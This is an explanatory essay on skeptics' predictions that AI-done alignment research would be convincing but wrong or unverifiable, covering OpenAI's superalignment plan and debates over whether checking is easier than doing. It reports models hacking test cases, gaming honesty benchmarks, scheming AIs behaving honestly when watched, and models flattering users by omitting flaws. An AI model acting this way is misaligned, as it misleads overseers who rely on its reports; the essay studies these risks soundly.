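# Skeptics' predictions that AI-generated alignment research would be unreliable or unverifiable

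## The plan to have AI do alignment research, and what skeptics predicted

Alignment research is work on making AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend, and on finding out whether they do. In automated alignment research, an AI system does this work. Since 2022, people at OpenAI, Anthropic and elsewhere have proposed giving AI a growing share of it. They worry that AI will become too capable for its developers to supervise before the fairly small number of human researchers work out what to do about that.

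Skeptics responded almost immediately, predicting that AI systems would produce alignment research that looked right but was wrong, that checking this research would be as hard as doing it, and that an AI would need to be aligned before it could help with alignment.

### What an alignment researcher does

Suppose a company is about to release a chat model and wants to know whether the model will lie to customers. It could use MASK, which Anthropic lists among the public benchmarks for deception (a benchmark is a fixed set of test items with a rule for scoring them). The tester asks the model a factual question in a neutral setting, then raises the same matter in a situation where a false answer would be convenient, for instance by telling the model to act as press officer for a firm with something to hide. If the model contradicts its earlier answer, that counts as a lie. An alignment researcher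 might run this test, train the model on examples of honest answers under pressure, run the test again, and report that the rate of lying fell from, say, 40% to 10%.

Parts of this are easy to check. Anyone can see whether the code runs and count the contradictions again. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) at the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI, call this kind of work a "crisp task" in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*. A crisp task has clear criteria for success, and experts reliably agree on whether a result meets them.

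The fall from 40% to 10% could mean that the model became more honest, or that it learned to recognise the style of the test questions and will go on lying to customers. Recounting the results can't settle which explanation is right. Interpreting them is a fuzzy task, one without clear criteria of success, on which reasonable experts may disagree even when they have the same numbers.

Fuzziness alone does little harm. Nobody can write down exactly what makes a picture a picture of a bus, yet people are very good at recognizing one. The problem lies with what Bowkis and colleagues call hard-to-supervise tasks, which are fuzzy tasks on which human judgement is systematically flawed. People tend to err in the same direction on these tasks, so asking more people doesn't help much. The institute's researchers count two pieces of alignment research as especially important tasks of this kind. One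 is deciding what a test result implies about how an AI will behave once it is in use. The other is combining many such results into an overall safety assessment, a judgement of how likely the next AI system is to be safe.

Both are hard because nobody can measure alignment directly. Researchers can test a model's skill at mathematics, but they can't put a powerful AI in charge of something important to see whether it does something terrible. So they use alignment proxies, which are measurable stand-ins such as how often a model lies on the MASK benchmark.

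Proxies can lead to reward hacking, which means raising a score without achieving what the score was supposed to measure. The standard examples come from programming, where a model asked for a program that passes a set of tests may write one that passes them but does nothing else. Jan Leike, who led alignment work at OpenAI and later moved to Anthropic, wrote in *Alignment is not solved* (2026) that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from early 2025, "loves hacking test cases". An AI doing alignment research with the same habit could find a training method that improves a model's MASK score without making the model more honest.

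None of that requires scheming, in which an AI covertly and strategically pursues a hidden objective. A model can occasionally reward hack without scheming, and much of the skeptics' case rests only on mistakes and bad habits. Skeptics use the word "slop" for work that looks competent but is wrong or useless, with no intent to deceive.

The main hope for dealing with these problems is scalable oversight, a family of methods that help people judge AI work they could not judge unaided. In one version, a second AI points out flaws in the first one's work. In another, called debate, two AI systems argue opposite sides and a person decides which argument holds up. A third breaks a question that is too hard to judge into smaller ones that people can answer. The French AI safety centre CeSIA notes in its textbook that these techniques are viable only if verifying an answer is easier than producing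 it. The dispute is largely about whether that condition holds.

### The plan, from 2022 to 2026

Leike published the plan on 29 March 2022 as "A minimal viable product for alignment" on his blog, *Musings on the Alignment Problem*. In start-ups, a minimal viable product is the simplest version of a product that does the job. Leike's version was an AI system aligned and capable enough to speed up research on aligning more capable systems. People would need to build one such system and then use it to find the rest of the solution, rather than solve alignment once and for all themselves.

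Leike thought this plan was modest in several ways. The system wouldn't need to be smarter than the best human experts, because it could work faster and try many things in parallel. It wouldn't need access to the open internet. It also wouldn't need to be fully aligned, so long as it sometimes told people something helpful. Leike thought the field had more good ideas than people to pursue them, and that automation would let a laboratory make progress by spending money on computing power.

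He also supported the plan by saying he found it a lot easier to evaluate an alignment idea than to come up with a good one. He asked readers to imagine the best of 100 or 1,000,000 ideas drawn from a future language model, which would require someone to identify the best one.

He admitted a different drawback, which was that an AI able to speed up alignment research could probably also speed up the development of more powerful AI, because much of the daily work in alignment is ordinary machine learning. He expected AI to automate that development anyway.

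OpenAI adopted the idea in its alignment plan of August 2022, which had three parts: training models on human feedback, training models to assist human evaluators, and training AI systems to do alignment research. On 5 July 2023, OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* announced a team to build "a roughly human-level automated alignment researcher" and then run it at enormous scale to align superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people. Leike and Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, would lead the team. It had four years, until mid-2027, and 20% of the computing power the company had secured to date.

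The announcement gave three steps for aligning the automated researcher itself. The team would develop a training method for tasks that people struggle to evaluate, using scalable oversight and studying how models generalise to tasks that nobody can supervise. It would then validate the resulting model by automating the search for problematic behaviour and internal workings. Finally, it would deliberately train some misaligned models and test whether its techniques detected them. A footnote added that solving the problem included giving evidence and arguments that convince the machine learning and safety community. A skeptic could accept all of this and still worry that the community would be convinced by evidence and arguments that are wrong.

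In AXRP's July 2023 podcast episode *Superalignment with Jan Leike*, Leike talked of automated researchers doing "thousands of years of equivalent work within every week". *Could We Automate AI Alignment Research?*, an essay prompted by the interview, used Amdahl's law to work out what this would take. If AI does a share *p* of the work instantly and people do the rest at their old pace, the whole job goes at most 1/(1 − *p*) times faster. Automating half the work doubles the speed, and automating 90% makes it ten times faster. Doing a thousand years of work in a week means going about 52,000 times faster, which requires *p* to be about 99.998% and leaves people with two hours of work in every 100,000.

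The essay presented a more modest scenario as more realistic. In it, an AI writes papers that would each have taken a person 100 hours, and a person spends one hour reading and evaluating each of them. Research then goes 100 times faster. But if each paper takes as long to check as it would have taken a person to write, the speed-up disappears. The plan therefore works only if checking research takes much less time than doing it. Leike thought it did. In 2023 he told the careers organisation 80,000 Hours that evaluation is easier than generation for many tasks, "including alignment research".

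The Superalignment team lasted less than a year. OpenAI dissolved it in May 2024, after Sutskever and Leike resigned. According to a September 2024 TIME profile archived by Longterm Wiki, Leike accused the company of failing to give the team the computing power it needed, despite OpenAI's public pledge. He joined Anthropic and continued the plan there, with a team that works on how to align an automated alignment researcher.

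The plan remains well supported in 2026. Anthropic, which has since set AI agents to work on alignment problems with a measurable score, says that automating alignment research matters more as AI "begins to build itself", because safety research has to keep pace. Leike subtitled his January 2026 post "But it increasingly looks solvable". Bowkis and colleagues doubt that the plan will work as it stands, but they call it "a leading proposal" for aligning superintelligence.

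They also describe it more precisely than its early advocates did. In their scenario, developers have a first AI researcher, Agent 0, and have confirmed that it isn't scheming. Agent 0 and human researchers together study how to align its successor, Agent 1, and write an overall safety assessment of it. If the assessment is good enough, the developers deploy Agent 1, which joins the workforce that assesses Agent 2, and so on. People delegate more at each round. Early on they choose the research directions and assemble the safety assessments themselves. Later they act more like a funding body reading reports from its grant holders. The hope is that each step up in capability is small enough for the current agent to handle the next one. The obvious weakness is that a wrong assessment anywhere in the chain puts a misaligned AI on the research staff.

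### The three predictions and their dates

Two of the three predictions appeared soon after the plan did. In April 2022 John Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher, made both in a short comment replying to Leike's proposal.

One prediction was that AI help would produce convincing but wrong work. Wentworth wrote that searching for research that looks promising to a human reviewer "will also automatically incentivize strategies which fool the human reviewer". His argument was about the selection process, so it applied even if the AI didn't want to fool anybody. He wrote more about this in 2023.

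Wentworth's comment is an earlier and more direct source for this prediction than Eliezer Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin* (June 2022), though readers sometimes trace the prediction to Yudkowsky. He co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and is the field's best-known pessimist, and *AGI Ruin* is his list of reasons to expect catastrophe. In item 38, he complains that AI safety has no "recognition function to distinguish real progress if it took place", and that a billion dollars would buy mostly noise. He was writing about human researchers and their funders. The same worry applies fairly well to AI labour, but he didn't make that connection in item 38.

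In the most carefully worded modern version of this prediction, Bowkis and colleagues argue that automated research could produce "compelling but catastrophically misleading safety assessments" even when no AI involved is scheming. Each paper might be correct within its stated uncertainty, while the overall judgement someone draws from them is badly wrong.

In the next sentence, Wentworth predicted that checking is as hard as doing: "Evaluation is not actually easier than generation, when Goodhart is the main problem". Goodhart's law says that a measure stops being a good measure once people optimise for it. Wentworth limited the claim to cases where this is the main problem, and agreed that the difficulty of evaluation varies by field and that checking is easier in mathematics, for example.

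Yudkowsky's version, item 30 of the list, has no such condition: "There is no pivotal output of an AGI that is humanly checkable". AGI is artificial general intelligence, an AI at least as capable as people in every area. A pivotal output is one powerful enough to stop anybody else from building a dangerous AI. The claim is narrower than Wentworth's because it leaves out ordinary research papers, but it allows no exceptions among the outputs it covers.

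The prediction that an AI must be aligned before it can help with alignment is harder to date. In April 2022 Paul Christiano, who had earlier led a team on language-model alignment at OpenAI, wrote that Yudkowsky had long been confident of something like it, namely that any AI smart enough to help with alignment would also be smart enough to be trying to kill people. Christiano added that he had never found this very compelling. The view was therefore circulating before *AGI Ruin*, which states it in general form as item 5. *On AGI Ruin*, a point-by-point response, reproduces the passage, in which Yudkowsky wrote that people keep asking why we don't use AI only for some safe-sounding purpose X. One of his two usual answers was that "doing X in fact takes very powerful cognition that is not passively safe". A passively safe system is one too weak to do much damage even if its goals are wrong.

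OpenAI itself seems to have been the first organisation to clearly apply Yudkowsky's general argument to alignment research, two months after he made it. Its August 2022 plan listed the skeptics' most practical objection among its own caveats. It conceded that the least capable models able to help with alignment research "might already be too dangerous if not properly aligned", in which case the company would not get much help from its own systems. By the following summer, *Could We Automate AI Alignment Research?* treated this as an obvious chicken-and-egg problem and answered that the whole plan depends on the automated researcher being easier to align than superintelligence.

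Around the turn of 2023, Yudkowsky and his MIRI colleague Nate Soares also encouraged readers to write their own views of OpenAI's plan, and *My thoughts on OpenAI's alignment plan* is one of the responses. The critical literature grew quickly after that, though critics had already made its main predictions.

### Weak and strong versions

Each prediction has a mild form that almost nobody disputes and an extreme form that, if true, would make the plan fail. Much confusion comes from switching between the two.

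| Prediction | Weak version | Strong version |
|---|---|---|
| AI help yields convincing but wrong work | Some of what AI systems produce today looks sound and contains errors, so people need to check it | AI at or above the level of the best human researchers will make errors that survive every available check |
| Checking is as hard as doing | Checking takes a lot of expert time and misses things | Past that level, people cannot tell good alignment research from bad, even with AI assistance |
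| Helpers must be aligned first | An AI with bad habits such as reward hacking does worse research and needs watching | Any AI capable enough to solve alignment is already dangerous unless somebody has aligned it |

Leike accepted much of this from the start. In the same exchange of April 2022, he agreed that people would eventually find it very difficult to tell good AI proposals from those that only look good. He thought it unlikely that unaided people could reject every bad proposal, although he wasn't certain they would fail with the first useful systems. He was relying on people with AI assistants, whom he expected to be better at evaluating alignment proposals than at generating them. The planners and the skeptics therefore agree that somebody must check the work, but disagree about whether any checking, with whatever help, will be enough once the AI is at least as good as the best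 human researchers.

Researchers can test the weak versions of these predictions on current systems, and the tests are fairly simple to design. They can give an AI agent a research problem and have experts go through the result. They can also plant errors in a paper and count how many the reviewers find, or give an AI a task that it can't honestly complete and see what it reports.

The strong versions of these predictions mostly can't be tested yet, because they concern AI researchers that match or outperform people at alignment research as a whole, including the parts that are hard to supervise. Bowkis and colleagues write that researchers can reliably test alignment solutions only on weaker-than-human models, where misalignment is often easy to catch. The more optimistic *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) acknowledges a similar limit. Its results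 cover failures that public benchmarks or automated auditing tools can measure, and they may not carry over to open-ended research that is hard to supervise.

Today's experiments can support the strong version of the skeptics' claim but can hardly weaken it. If experts miss many of the errors made by an AI less capable than they are, that is bad news for the plan at every level, since a more capable AI will presumably make subtler ones. If they catch nearly all of them, the strong version is barely affected. Yudkowsky wrote in 2022 that many of the problems would not naturally appear in systems too weak to be dangerous, so he too would have predicted good results from such systems. This is a fair criticism of the claim as a scientific hypothesis, but not a reason to think it false. Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic who does not oppose the company's approach, argues in *Alignment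 remains a hard, unsolved problem* that alignment could still prove about as difficult as the Apollo programme, and that not much evidence so far rules this out.

Researchers have stand-ins for the strong case. Bowkis and colleagues suggest having a non-specialist supervise the AI, with various kinds of assistance, on tasks that only a specialist can judge, then asking a specialist how it went. They also suggest using finished research projects whose results came out too late to be in a model's training data. In weak-to-strong supervision, researchers train a stronger model using only the judgements of a weaker one, which takes the place of the outclassed human. Leike's team gave this last problem to its own automated alignment researcher (AAR), an AI agent that proposes, runs and analyses experiments with little human direction. Leike explained on X in 2026 that most alignment research "is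 not very crisp", and that progress on scalable oversight would let such agents take on fuzzier problems, where people can give only weak supervision. In all of these set-ups, though, somebody has the right answer and can say afterwards whether the supervision worked, which isn't true of the research that the strong predictions are about.

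## Arguments about whether research is easier to check than to do

For the plan to work, checking AI research has to be quick enough to save time and thorough enough to catch the mistakes that matter. Checking can be quick without being thorough, so a good argument for one isn't necessarily a good argument for the other.

### Why checking looks easier

In some fields, checking an answer is enormously faster than finding it. *Asymmetric generation / verification costs* (Cook, 2024) gives the standard example from cryptography. Recovering two 1,000-digit primes from their product is practically impossible, but anyone who claims to have found them can prove it in a split second by multiplying them. On a smaller scale, finding two whole numbers above 1 whose product is 8,051 takes a while with pencil and paper, but confirming that 83 and 97 work takes half a minute.

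Computer scientists call the class of problems like this NP. Roughly, a problem is in NP if every correct "yes" answer has a short proof that a computer can check quickly, meaning in time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. P is the class of problems that a computer can also solve quickly. Most computer scientists believe that P and NP are different, though nobody has proved it. If they are right, some problems have solutions that are easy to check but very hard to find.

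Many everyday tasks are also easier to check than to do. Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law*, gives the examples of sudoku, crosswords, and websites like Instagram, which take a team of engineers years to write but which a visitor can quickly see are working. People routinely delegate on this basis. A scientist reviews a paper in far less time than it took to write, and an auditor can often expose a fraud with a tiny fraction of the effort that went into it.

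Leike thinks academic research, including alignment research, is also easier to check than to do. His 2022 proposal, *Alignment MVP*, gives a fallback argument that doesn't depend on these examples. If people can't recognise a good alignment proposal even with AI assistance, they can't recognise one written by a person either, and nobody will adopt it. Giving up on automation therefore wouldn't solve the problem.

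This is a decent reply to anyone who trusts human research and distrusts AI research only because research is hard to judge. But people judging a proposal usually have more than its text to go on. They know something about the author, for instance that she is honestly trying to get it right and would mention a flaw if she saw one. Her proposal may contain mistakes, but nobody searched through a million proposals to find the one reviewers like best, which is roughly what Leike suggested doing with a language model.

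### A problem that is easier to solve than to check

Wentworth thinks the mathematical examples prove much less than they seem to. NP is by definition the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check. He argues in *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General* that the examples therefore show only that checking is easier than solving among problems that are easy to check.

He then gave a problem where checking is harder than doing. A computer program halts if it eventually finishes. Writing a program that halts is easy, since one line that prints "hello" will do. Whether a given program halts is sometimes obvious, but it follows from Alan Turing's work in 1936 that no single method gives the right answer for every program.

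The proof starts by assuming that a perfect checker exists, a program that can read any other program and correctly report whether it halts. A programmer could then write a program that passes its own code to the checker and does the opposite of what the checker reports, looping for ever if the report is "halts" and stopping if the report is "runs for ever". Either way the report is wrong, so no checker can correctly report whether every program halts, even though writing a program that halts is trivial.

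Several commenters objected that writing a program that halts and checking whether a program halts are not comparable tasks, because the writer can choose any program while the checker has to handle all of them. Any given program either halts or doesn't, and for the programs a sensible writer would choose, it is easy to tell which, because code that contains no loops and never calls itself halts.

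One of them suggested a better example. It's easy to produce a number that is the product of exactly two primes by multiplying two primes together. Confirming that property from the number alone is very hard, because as far as anyone knows you have to factor it. This partly fixes the mismatch, since the easy method now produces the hard cases. Checking becomes easy again if the writer supplies the two primes along with the number, so how hard something is to check depends a lot on what its maker provides with it.

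The most important reply in the comments builds on this by arguing that a checker doesn't have to reach a verdict on everything she receives. If she asks for a program that halts and can't make sense of the one she gets, she can ask for a clearer one. The commenter compared this to asking someone for a pile of sand more than six inches tall. Checking a pile of 6.0000001 inches would take precise instruments and some philosophical clarification of what "tall" means, but the person who asked for it can just request a taller pile.

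This seems right as a reply to the halting example. As a policy for alignment research, it guards against obscurity, but a laboratory that rejects every result its reviewers can't follow will also lose the correct ones. The loss may be small if the AI is about as good as the best human experts, because one expert can usually follow another given enough time. If the AI is far better than they are, the laboratory might lose most of what the AI has to offer.

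The policy does not help, however, with work that seems perfectly clear but is wrong. Skeptics in the same discussion said this was the case to worry about. They argued that checking becomes hard when an adversary is looking for outputs that fool both the checking procedure and the person running it. They also said that reviewing papers is easier than writing them only because reviewers don't need to catch everything, and that almost nobody would feel competent to review if missing an error carried a death sentence. One reply was that nobody would feel competent to write papers on those terms either.

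A better answer is that flaws are easy to confirm once somebody finds them. It's extremely hard to tell whether a large program has a security hole, but if Alice says she has found one, she can demonstrate it by breaking in. Scalable oversight with AI critics relies on this. The commenter who made the point challenged others to produce a flaw that remains hard to recognise even after someone points it out. He had looked at entries to the Underhanded C contest, in which programmers hide malicious behaviour in innocent-looking code, and found that lay people could recognise the trick fairly quickly when shown it.

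Skeptics responded that such flaws would mostly escape notice even if they were common, so not having seen any is weak evidence. That's true, but people can look in fields where hidden flaws eventually become known, such as software.

The weak point is that confirming a flaw is easy but confirming that there are no flaws isn't. AI critics help with the second task only if they would have found any flaws that existed. Suppose developers fix each problem an AI critic reports until it reports nothing more. They must then decide whether the work is sound or the critic has missed something.

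Many claims in alignment research are easier to disprove than to prove. One transcript can show that a model lied to a customer, but no number of honest answers on a benchmark like MASK can prove that it never will, because that claim covers every conversation it will ever have.

### Selecting for persuasiveness

In the discussion under Leike's 2022 proposal, a commenter illustrated the worry with invented figures. There are 2^10000 possible documents that are 10,000 bits long, a bit being a single 0 or 1. Perhaps 2^1000 of them are coherent English, and 2^200 of those are alignment proposals that look promising to a human reviewer. Of the promising ones, 2^100 are correct and would produce an aligned AI, which is only one in every 2^100.

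Each bit of selection halves the number of candidates. Narrowing all documents to the promising ones takes 9,800 bits, which the reviewer supplies by rejecting whatever looks bad. Narrowing the promising ones to the correct ones takes another 100 bits, which she can't supply because, by assumption, every remaining proposal looks fine to her. If the AI picks at random among the promising proposals, the chance of getting a correct one is 2^100 divided by 2^200, or about one in 10^30. The commenter thought it plausible that people could find the missing 100 bits, which would have to come from something other than the reviewer's approval.

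Someone asked whether these 2^200 proposals would survive a week of study by a top researcher or only a quick look during training. The commenter replied that the number presumably falls with more study, perhaps to 2^150 after five years, but that the point still applies. On those figures, 50 bits are still missing, so the chance of a correct proposal is about one in a million billion.

Christiano objected that the counting argument would apply just as well to human authors. Nearly all the convincing proposals a person could write are also wrong, yet human researchers aren't wrong 10^30 times for every time they are right. He thought it more useful to imagine delegating the work to competent sociopaths who don't care whether the result is good. Fooling the evaluator is obviously easier than doing the job when the evaluation is short, but he expected good work to rapidly become the easier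 option when the evaluation is long and well-informed critics are looking for holes.

Wentworth defended the counting with a similar argument about ten-page documents. Requiring a document to be good as well as look good adds a constraint, and in a very large space an added constraint typically cuts the number of candidates exponentially. A person writing a proposal, he said, can observe her own thinking and has reason to trust it, which supplies much of the missing information. But an AI's thinking may be so unlike ours that it can more easily fake a line of reasoning people can follow than actually follow one.

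Another participant suggested training the AI to imitate existing alignment research instead of rewarding it for impressing reviewers. Its proposals would then be about as reliable as the human ones, which are not very reliable but are right far more often than one time in 10^30.

All of these replies rightly concern how the AI arrives at its proposals, because the example depends entirely on that. No AI picks at random among promising documents. If half the promising proposals an AI writes are correct, only one bit of information is missing, and if one in a thousand is correct, about ten bits are missing. The arithmetic is a good way to express how much a developer must know about an AI beyond the appeal of its work, but it gives no reason to think that the answer is 100 bits rather than one. It does show that more of the same selection won't help. If a reviewer can't tell convincing proposals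 from correct ones, asking for the most convincing of a million adds nothing, and may make things worse if the AI has learned what convinces her.

### Easier is not the same as easy

Christiano and Wentworth agree more than their exchanges suggest. Christiano wrote in 2022 that the gap between recognising and producing good work is massive in mathematics, physics and computer science, and small in fields that rest on complicated judgements, with alignment somewhere in the middle. Wentworth explained the variation by arguing that checking is easy where people already have precise, robust definitions of what they are looking for, and that alignment doesn't have them yet. Christiano answered that finding such a definition is harder than recognising one, and that "recognition is not trivial" is a different claim from "recognition is as hard as generation".

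A third participant brought up AES, a very widely used encryption standard. He guessed that designing AES took perhaps a tenth of the effort people had already spent learning what a good cipher looks like, mostly by finding ways to break bad ones. Even now nobody can prove that AES is secure. Whether checking is easier than designing therefore depends on whether you count the effort of learning how to check. Cryptographers have already done much of that work, while alignment researchers, who can't measure what they are trying to produce, have done rather little of it.

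Wentworth returned to the subject in *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, his best guess at the one belief that separates him from Christiano. He suspected that Christiano's underlying intuition is that checking is generally easy, not merely easier than doing. Readers who share Christiano's outlook objected that this misdescribes him and that they need only the weaker claim that checking is easier than doing. One said that he doesn't much care whether his refrigerator has hidden defects, unless building a better one from scratch would be easier than noticing them.

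That attitude is sensible for refrigerators, since imperfectly checking someone else's work is usually better than doing everything yourself. Wentworth replied that AI is different because of the harm a single oversight can do. He argued that if people's survival depends on a system having even one property that is hard to verify, nobody can safely outsource that system's alignment. His candidates for such properties included whether the system is strategically deceiving people and whether it will build another AI.

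If research is easier to check than to do, as Christiano's side argues, then a developer who is going to build the next system regardless is better off with AI help than without it. But this doesn't show that the resulting safety assessment is good enough to act on. That requires checking to be reliable in absolute terms, no matter how much harder the research is to do.

### Judging the work or judging the worker

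*Can we safely automate alignment research?*, a long 2025 essay by Joe Carlsmith, gives the most careful account of what checking could involve. Carlsmith, a philosopher who is fairly hopeful about automating alignment research, separates judging an output from judging the process that produced it. For example, someone who wants to know whether a string theory textbook is accurate can try to follow the physics, or she can look at the authors' reputations and the peer review.

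Most real judgements mix the two. A detective believes Bob's alibi partly because the story is detailed and consistent, and partly because she doubts that Bob could invent it. If Bob were superintelligent, the same story would be much weaker evidence. Likewise, a manager's code review may catch every accidental bug but miss one that an employee deliberately hid. The review is good enough if the manager has other reasons to think the employee isn't hiding anything.

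Carlsmith considers judging outputs through direct human review and various kinds of scalable oversight. He doubts that these methods can work for research of any difficulty. A huge team of casual online workers probably couldn't evaluate new research in string theory, however finely the task was divided and however many debates they heard. But the plan to automate alignment research only requires AIs to work at the level of top human experts, and human experts are much better placed to evaluate that work.

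Judging the process means using an AI's behaviour on work that people can check to predict its behaviour on work that they can't. Suppose that people can mark physics problems of difficulty 1 and 2 but not 3. They can train an AI on problems of difficulty 1 and test it on difficulty 2. If it does well, they have some reason to expect good work at difficulty 3. Researchers can also try to read the AI's reasoning or its internal workings for signs of what it is trying to do. A scheming AI could perform honestly wherever it expects people to check, so the behavioural evidence is much weaker unless researchers can rule out scheming. Even without scheming, the extrapolation from difficulty 2 to 3 might fail exactly where the problems become too hard to mark.

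Carlsmith also sorts research by how people evaluate it. He puts what he calls "number go up" work at one end, where people check only whether some score improved. Normal science, the kind done in biology or physics, comes next. People argue about what an experiment means, but further experiments or formal mathematics limit the disagreement, and experts tend to converge. He counts much of alignment research as normal science, such as an experiment in which training models on insecure code made them notably misaligned in other ways. Alignment researchers even have some advantages over biologists, since they can look inside the systems they study and run experiments at the speed of a computer.

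Conceptual research is research that people can evaluate only by thinking and arguing about it. Philosophy and long-range forecasting are the standard examples, and their record is much worse, with disagreements that last for centuries. Some alignment research is like this, including work on what agency is, on which dangers to expect, and on approaches that nobody can test yet. Einstein's theory of relativity was a major conceptual advance, but it doesn't count as conceptual research in this sense because people could test its predictions and check its mathematics.

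He hopes that AI systems can first take over the experimental work, which people can evaluate reasonably well, and then use it to make the conceptual work easier to evaluate. He calls this a "one-two punch" in *Video and transcript of talk on automating alignment*. Automated researchers could run thousands of experiments on evaluation methods. They might keep recent string theory results out of a model's training data, then see whether physicists from other specialities can use the model to reach those results. They might plant subtle errors in philosophical arguments and see what kinds of assistance help readers find them. Or they might train a model only on text from before a certain date and score its forecasts of what happened next.

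This is probably the optimists' best idea, and it escapes the obvious charge of circularity. Carlsmith points out that you don't need to do much physics to build an AI that can do physics, and you may not need much conceptual alignment research to build an AI that can do that. But someone still has to make a conceptual judgment about whether a method that worked on string theory and planted errors will also work on a safety assessment, and no experiment settles that before the developers have to act. Carlsmith accepts that any adequate case for trusting the automated researcher is partly conceptual, since it means combining many kinds of evidence into one estimate of risk. He is cautiously optimistic that people can make this one case without major conceptual advances.

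Critics have also questioned whether normal science can be clearly separated from research that is harder to check. In the comments on *Can we safely automate alignment research*, one reader said he had looked up how long neurotransmitters take to be reabsorbed and found two figures, about 1 millisecond and about 10. Repeating the experiments would have confirmed both. He thought one group had measured something slightly different from what it believed it was measuring, and that somebody had to think of that before any data could help. He expected that some experimental alignment papers have the same defect, though he couldn't say which. An example would be an honesty benchmark that actually measures how well a model recognises honesty benchmarks.

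Carlsmith replied that conceptual thought is needed to have the idea but not to check it. If an AI suggests that the two groups measured different things, scientists can design an experiment to find out. The reader accepted Carlsmith's definition of conceptual research but disagreed with this point, because an AI might fail to make an important suggestion. A person who asks an AI whether a paper is missing something important can usually verify a gap it names, but she can't verify that nothing is missing if it answers that the paper looks fine. He said he had already seen language models flatter him in this way by not mentioning that a model he showed them was confused.

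Carlsmith saw this as a general difficulty in getting good work out of AI, no worse in alignment than elsewhere. If an AI is asked for a more efficient network design, nobody can verify that it has found the best one, but they can verify that the design is an improvement and use it. The comparison works well for making progress but less well for safety, where overlooking something can do far more harm than missing a gain in efficiency. Carlsmith makes much the same point about stakes, writing that a company can try again after a failed training run but may not be able to after a flawed safety assessment.

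### Capabilities research has a scoreboard

Carlsmith is somewhat reassured that companies also want to automate capabilities research, meaning work on making AI more powerful. Flattering users and cheating on tests cause problems there too, so companies have strong commercial reasons to fix them, and the fixes would also help alignment research.

A commenter on *Can we safely automate alignment research* replied that capabilities research can always be checked against outside measures of success. If a laboratory's internal tests mislead it, its customers will eventually notice and its revenue will suffer. Later, anyone could look at the world's output of chips and electricity. Alignment research has no equivalent, so people must ultimately rely on their own judgement, which may be faulty. The commenter concluded that capabilities research may be inherently easier to automate, in which case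 no amount of effort on automating alignment would remove the difference.

Carlsmith agreed that AI could very possibly speed up capabilities research more than alignment research. This is a serious concession, because the plan needs alignment research to keep up. Making alignment research ten times faster would be very valuable in itself, but not nearly enough if capabilities research became a hundred times faster. The objection concerns the relative speed of the two kinds of research and doesn't show that alignment research is impossible to check. Slowing capabilities research would ease the problem, so both Carlsmith and the commenter favour rules that would do this.

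### Which research each argument covers

*Three types of automated alignment work* (Owen Cotton-Barratt, 2026), published in November by the research organisation Forethought, divides the work slightly differently. Empirical research means designing and running experiments, while conceptual research is about what alignment is and how to achieve it. The third type, direct alignment work, is the engineering job of making one particular AI system more aligned, which includes auditing its training data and tasks and supervising it during training.

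His most useful change is to count the design of benchmarks and other measures as conceptual rather than empirical research. In practice the same people do both kinds of work, and he notes that choosing the measure is often the hardest part of an experimental project. But an AI can learn to raise a score long before anyone knows how to judge whether it has chosen a good one. He expects empirical research to become automated more or less by itself, because it needs nearly the same skills as capabilities research. So he sees little need to speed it up, and thinks people should prepare by specifying better measures for it to optimize.

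This somewhat weakens Carlsmith's hope. If the scores come from conceptual work, even a large number of automated experiments can be only as informative as the scores people chose for them, and a bad choice would affect all the experiments at once.

Of the three kinds of work, direct work is the hardest to classify as easier or harder to check than to do. Checking whether an AI auditor was right to flag a particular training example may take a minute, but checking whether a year of such audits made a model more aligned raises the original problem of how to tell whether a model is aligned. Cotton-Barratt imagines that in the limit, an AI that already cares about being aligned would direct its own further training, in a way closer to meditation than to self-performed neurosurgery. People would then be relying almost entirely on their judgement of the AI itself, and he grants that it would be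 difficult to be confident that it had started out close enough to aligned.

The argument that research is easier to check than to do therefore applies to a good deal of alignment research. It applies to checking whether a proof is valid, whether code reproduces a result, whether a training method raised a score on new test items, and whether a flaw that a critic reports is real. For these tasks, the argument holds even when the AI is far more capable than the person checking, for the same reason that a schoolchild can confirm the factors of a number she could never have factored.

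The skeptics' argument applies to the choice of what to measure and to claims that nothing has gone wrong, such as the claim that a model will not deceive its users or that a safety assessment has left out nothing important. These tasks are less common, but the decision to deploy the next AI system depends on them, so success on other tasks doesn't make up for getting these wrong.

Much of the day-to-day work of interpreting experiments falls in between. If someone suspects that a model has only learned to recognize the MASK questions, researchers can rewrite them in a different style and run the test again. They can run a similar check for every other explanation that a person or an AI manages to think of.

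## Arguments that AI would produce convincing but wrong alignment research

Wentworth's fullest case against delegating alignment research to AI is more about the people who would order the research than the AI. *Why Not Just Outsource Alignment Research To An AI?* (Wentworth, 2023) starts from a comedy sketch in which a client asks an expert to draw seven red lines, all strictly perpendicular to each other, some in green ink and some in transparent ink. The expert tries to explain that nobody can do this, but the client concludes that it is possible in principle.

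Wentworth thinks this is what usually happens when people outsource thinking they couldn't do themselves. The client can't specify the work, because she doesn't know which requests make sense, and she can't recognise a good answer. A dishonest expert can give her something that only looks right, and even an honest one may guess wrongly at what she needs. She will also struggle to choose a competent expert. Wentworth quotes the programmer Paul Graham, who blamed ugly American cars on company bosses with bad taste, since a boss without taste can't tell which designers are good. AI developers have a similar problem when they decide which behaviour to reward in training.

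In Wentworth's main example, someone asks a language model whether people will be happy with the results of a plan it has just proposed, and it answers yes. A colleague examines the model's internals and correctly reports that it is only predicting what text usually follows such a question. The boss correctly concludes that the model isn't trying to deceive anyone, and decides that they can therefore trust the answer. Nobody notices that the answer has nothing to do with whether the plan is any good. Wentworth guessed that at least 30% of the people who want to outsource alignment would see through this case, and he expected real failures to be subtler. The example fits the models of early 2023 better than today's, but the mistake is a general one. The team checked only for the danger it had in mind and took its absence to mean that nothing was wrong.

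The client in these stories doesn't learn that she has failed, so trial and error can't help her. Better software might help a little. Wentworth recalls a bomber whose pilots kept retracting the landing gear as they landed, because its lever was identical to the flap lever beside it. The mistakes stopped when somebody put a little rubber wheel on the landing gear lever. But the designer has to know which mistake to prevent, and in alignment that takes an alignment expert. So Wentworth advises people who hope to delegate alignment to learn more about it themselves, especially about aligning AI much smarter than people. He thinks even incomplete knowledge would make them noticeably better clients.

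### People outsource expert work all the time

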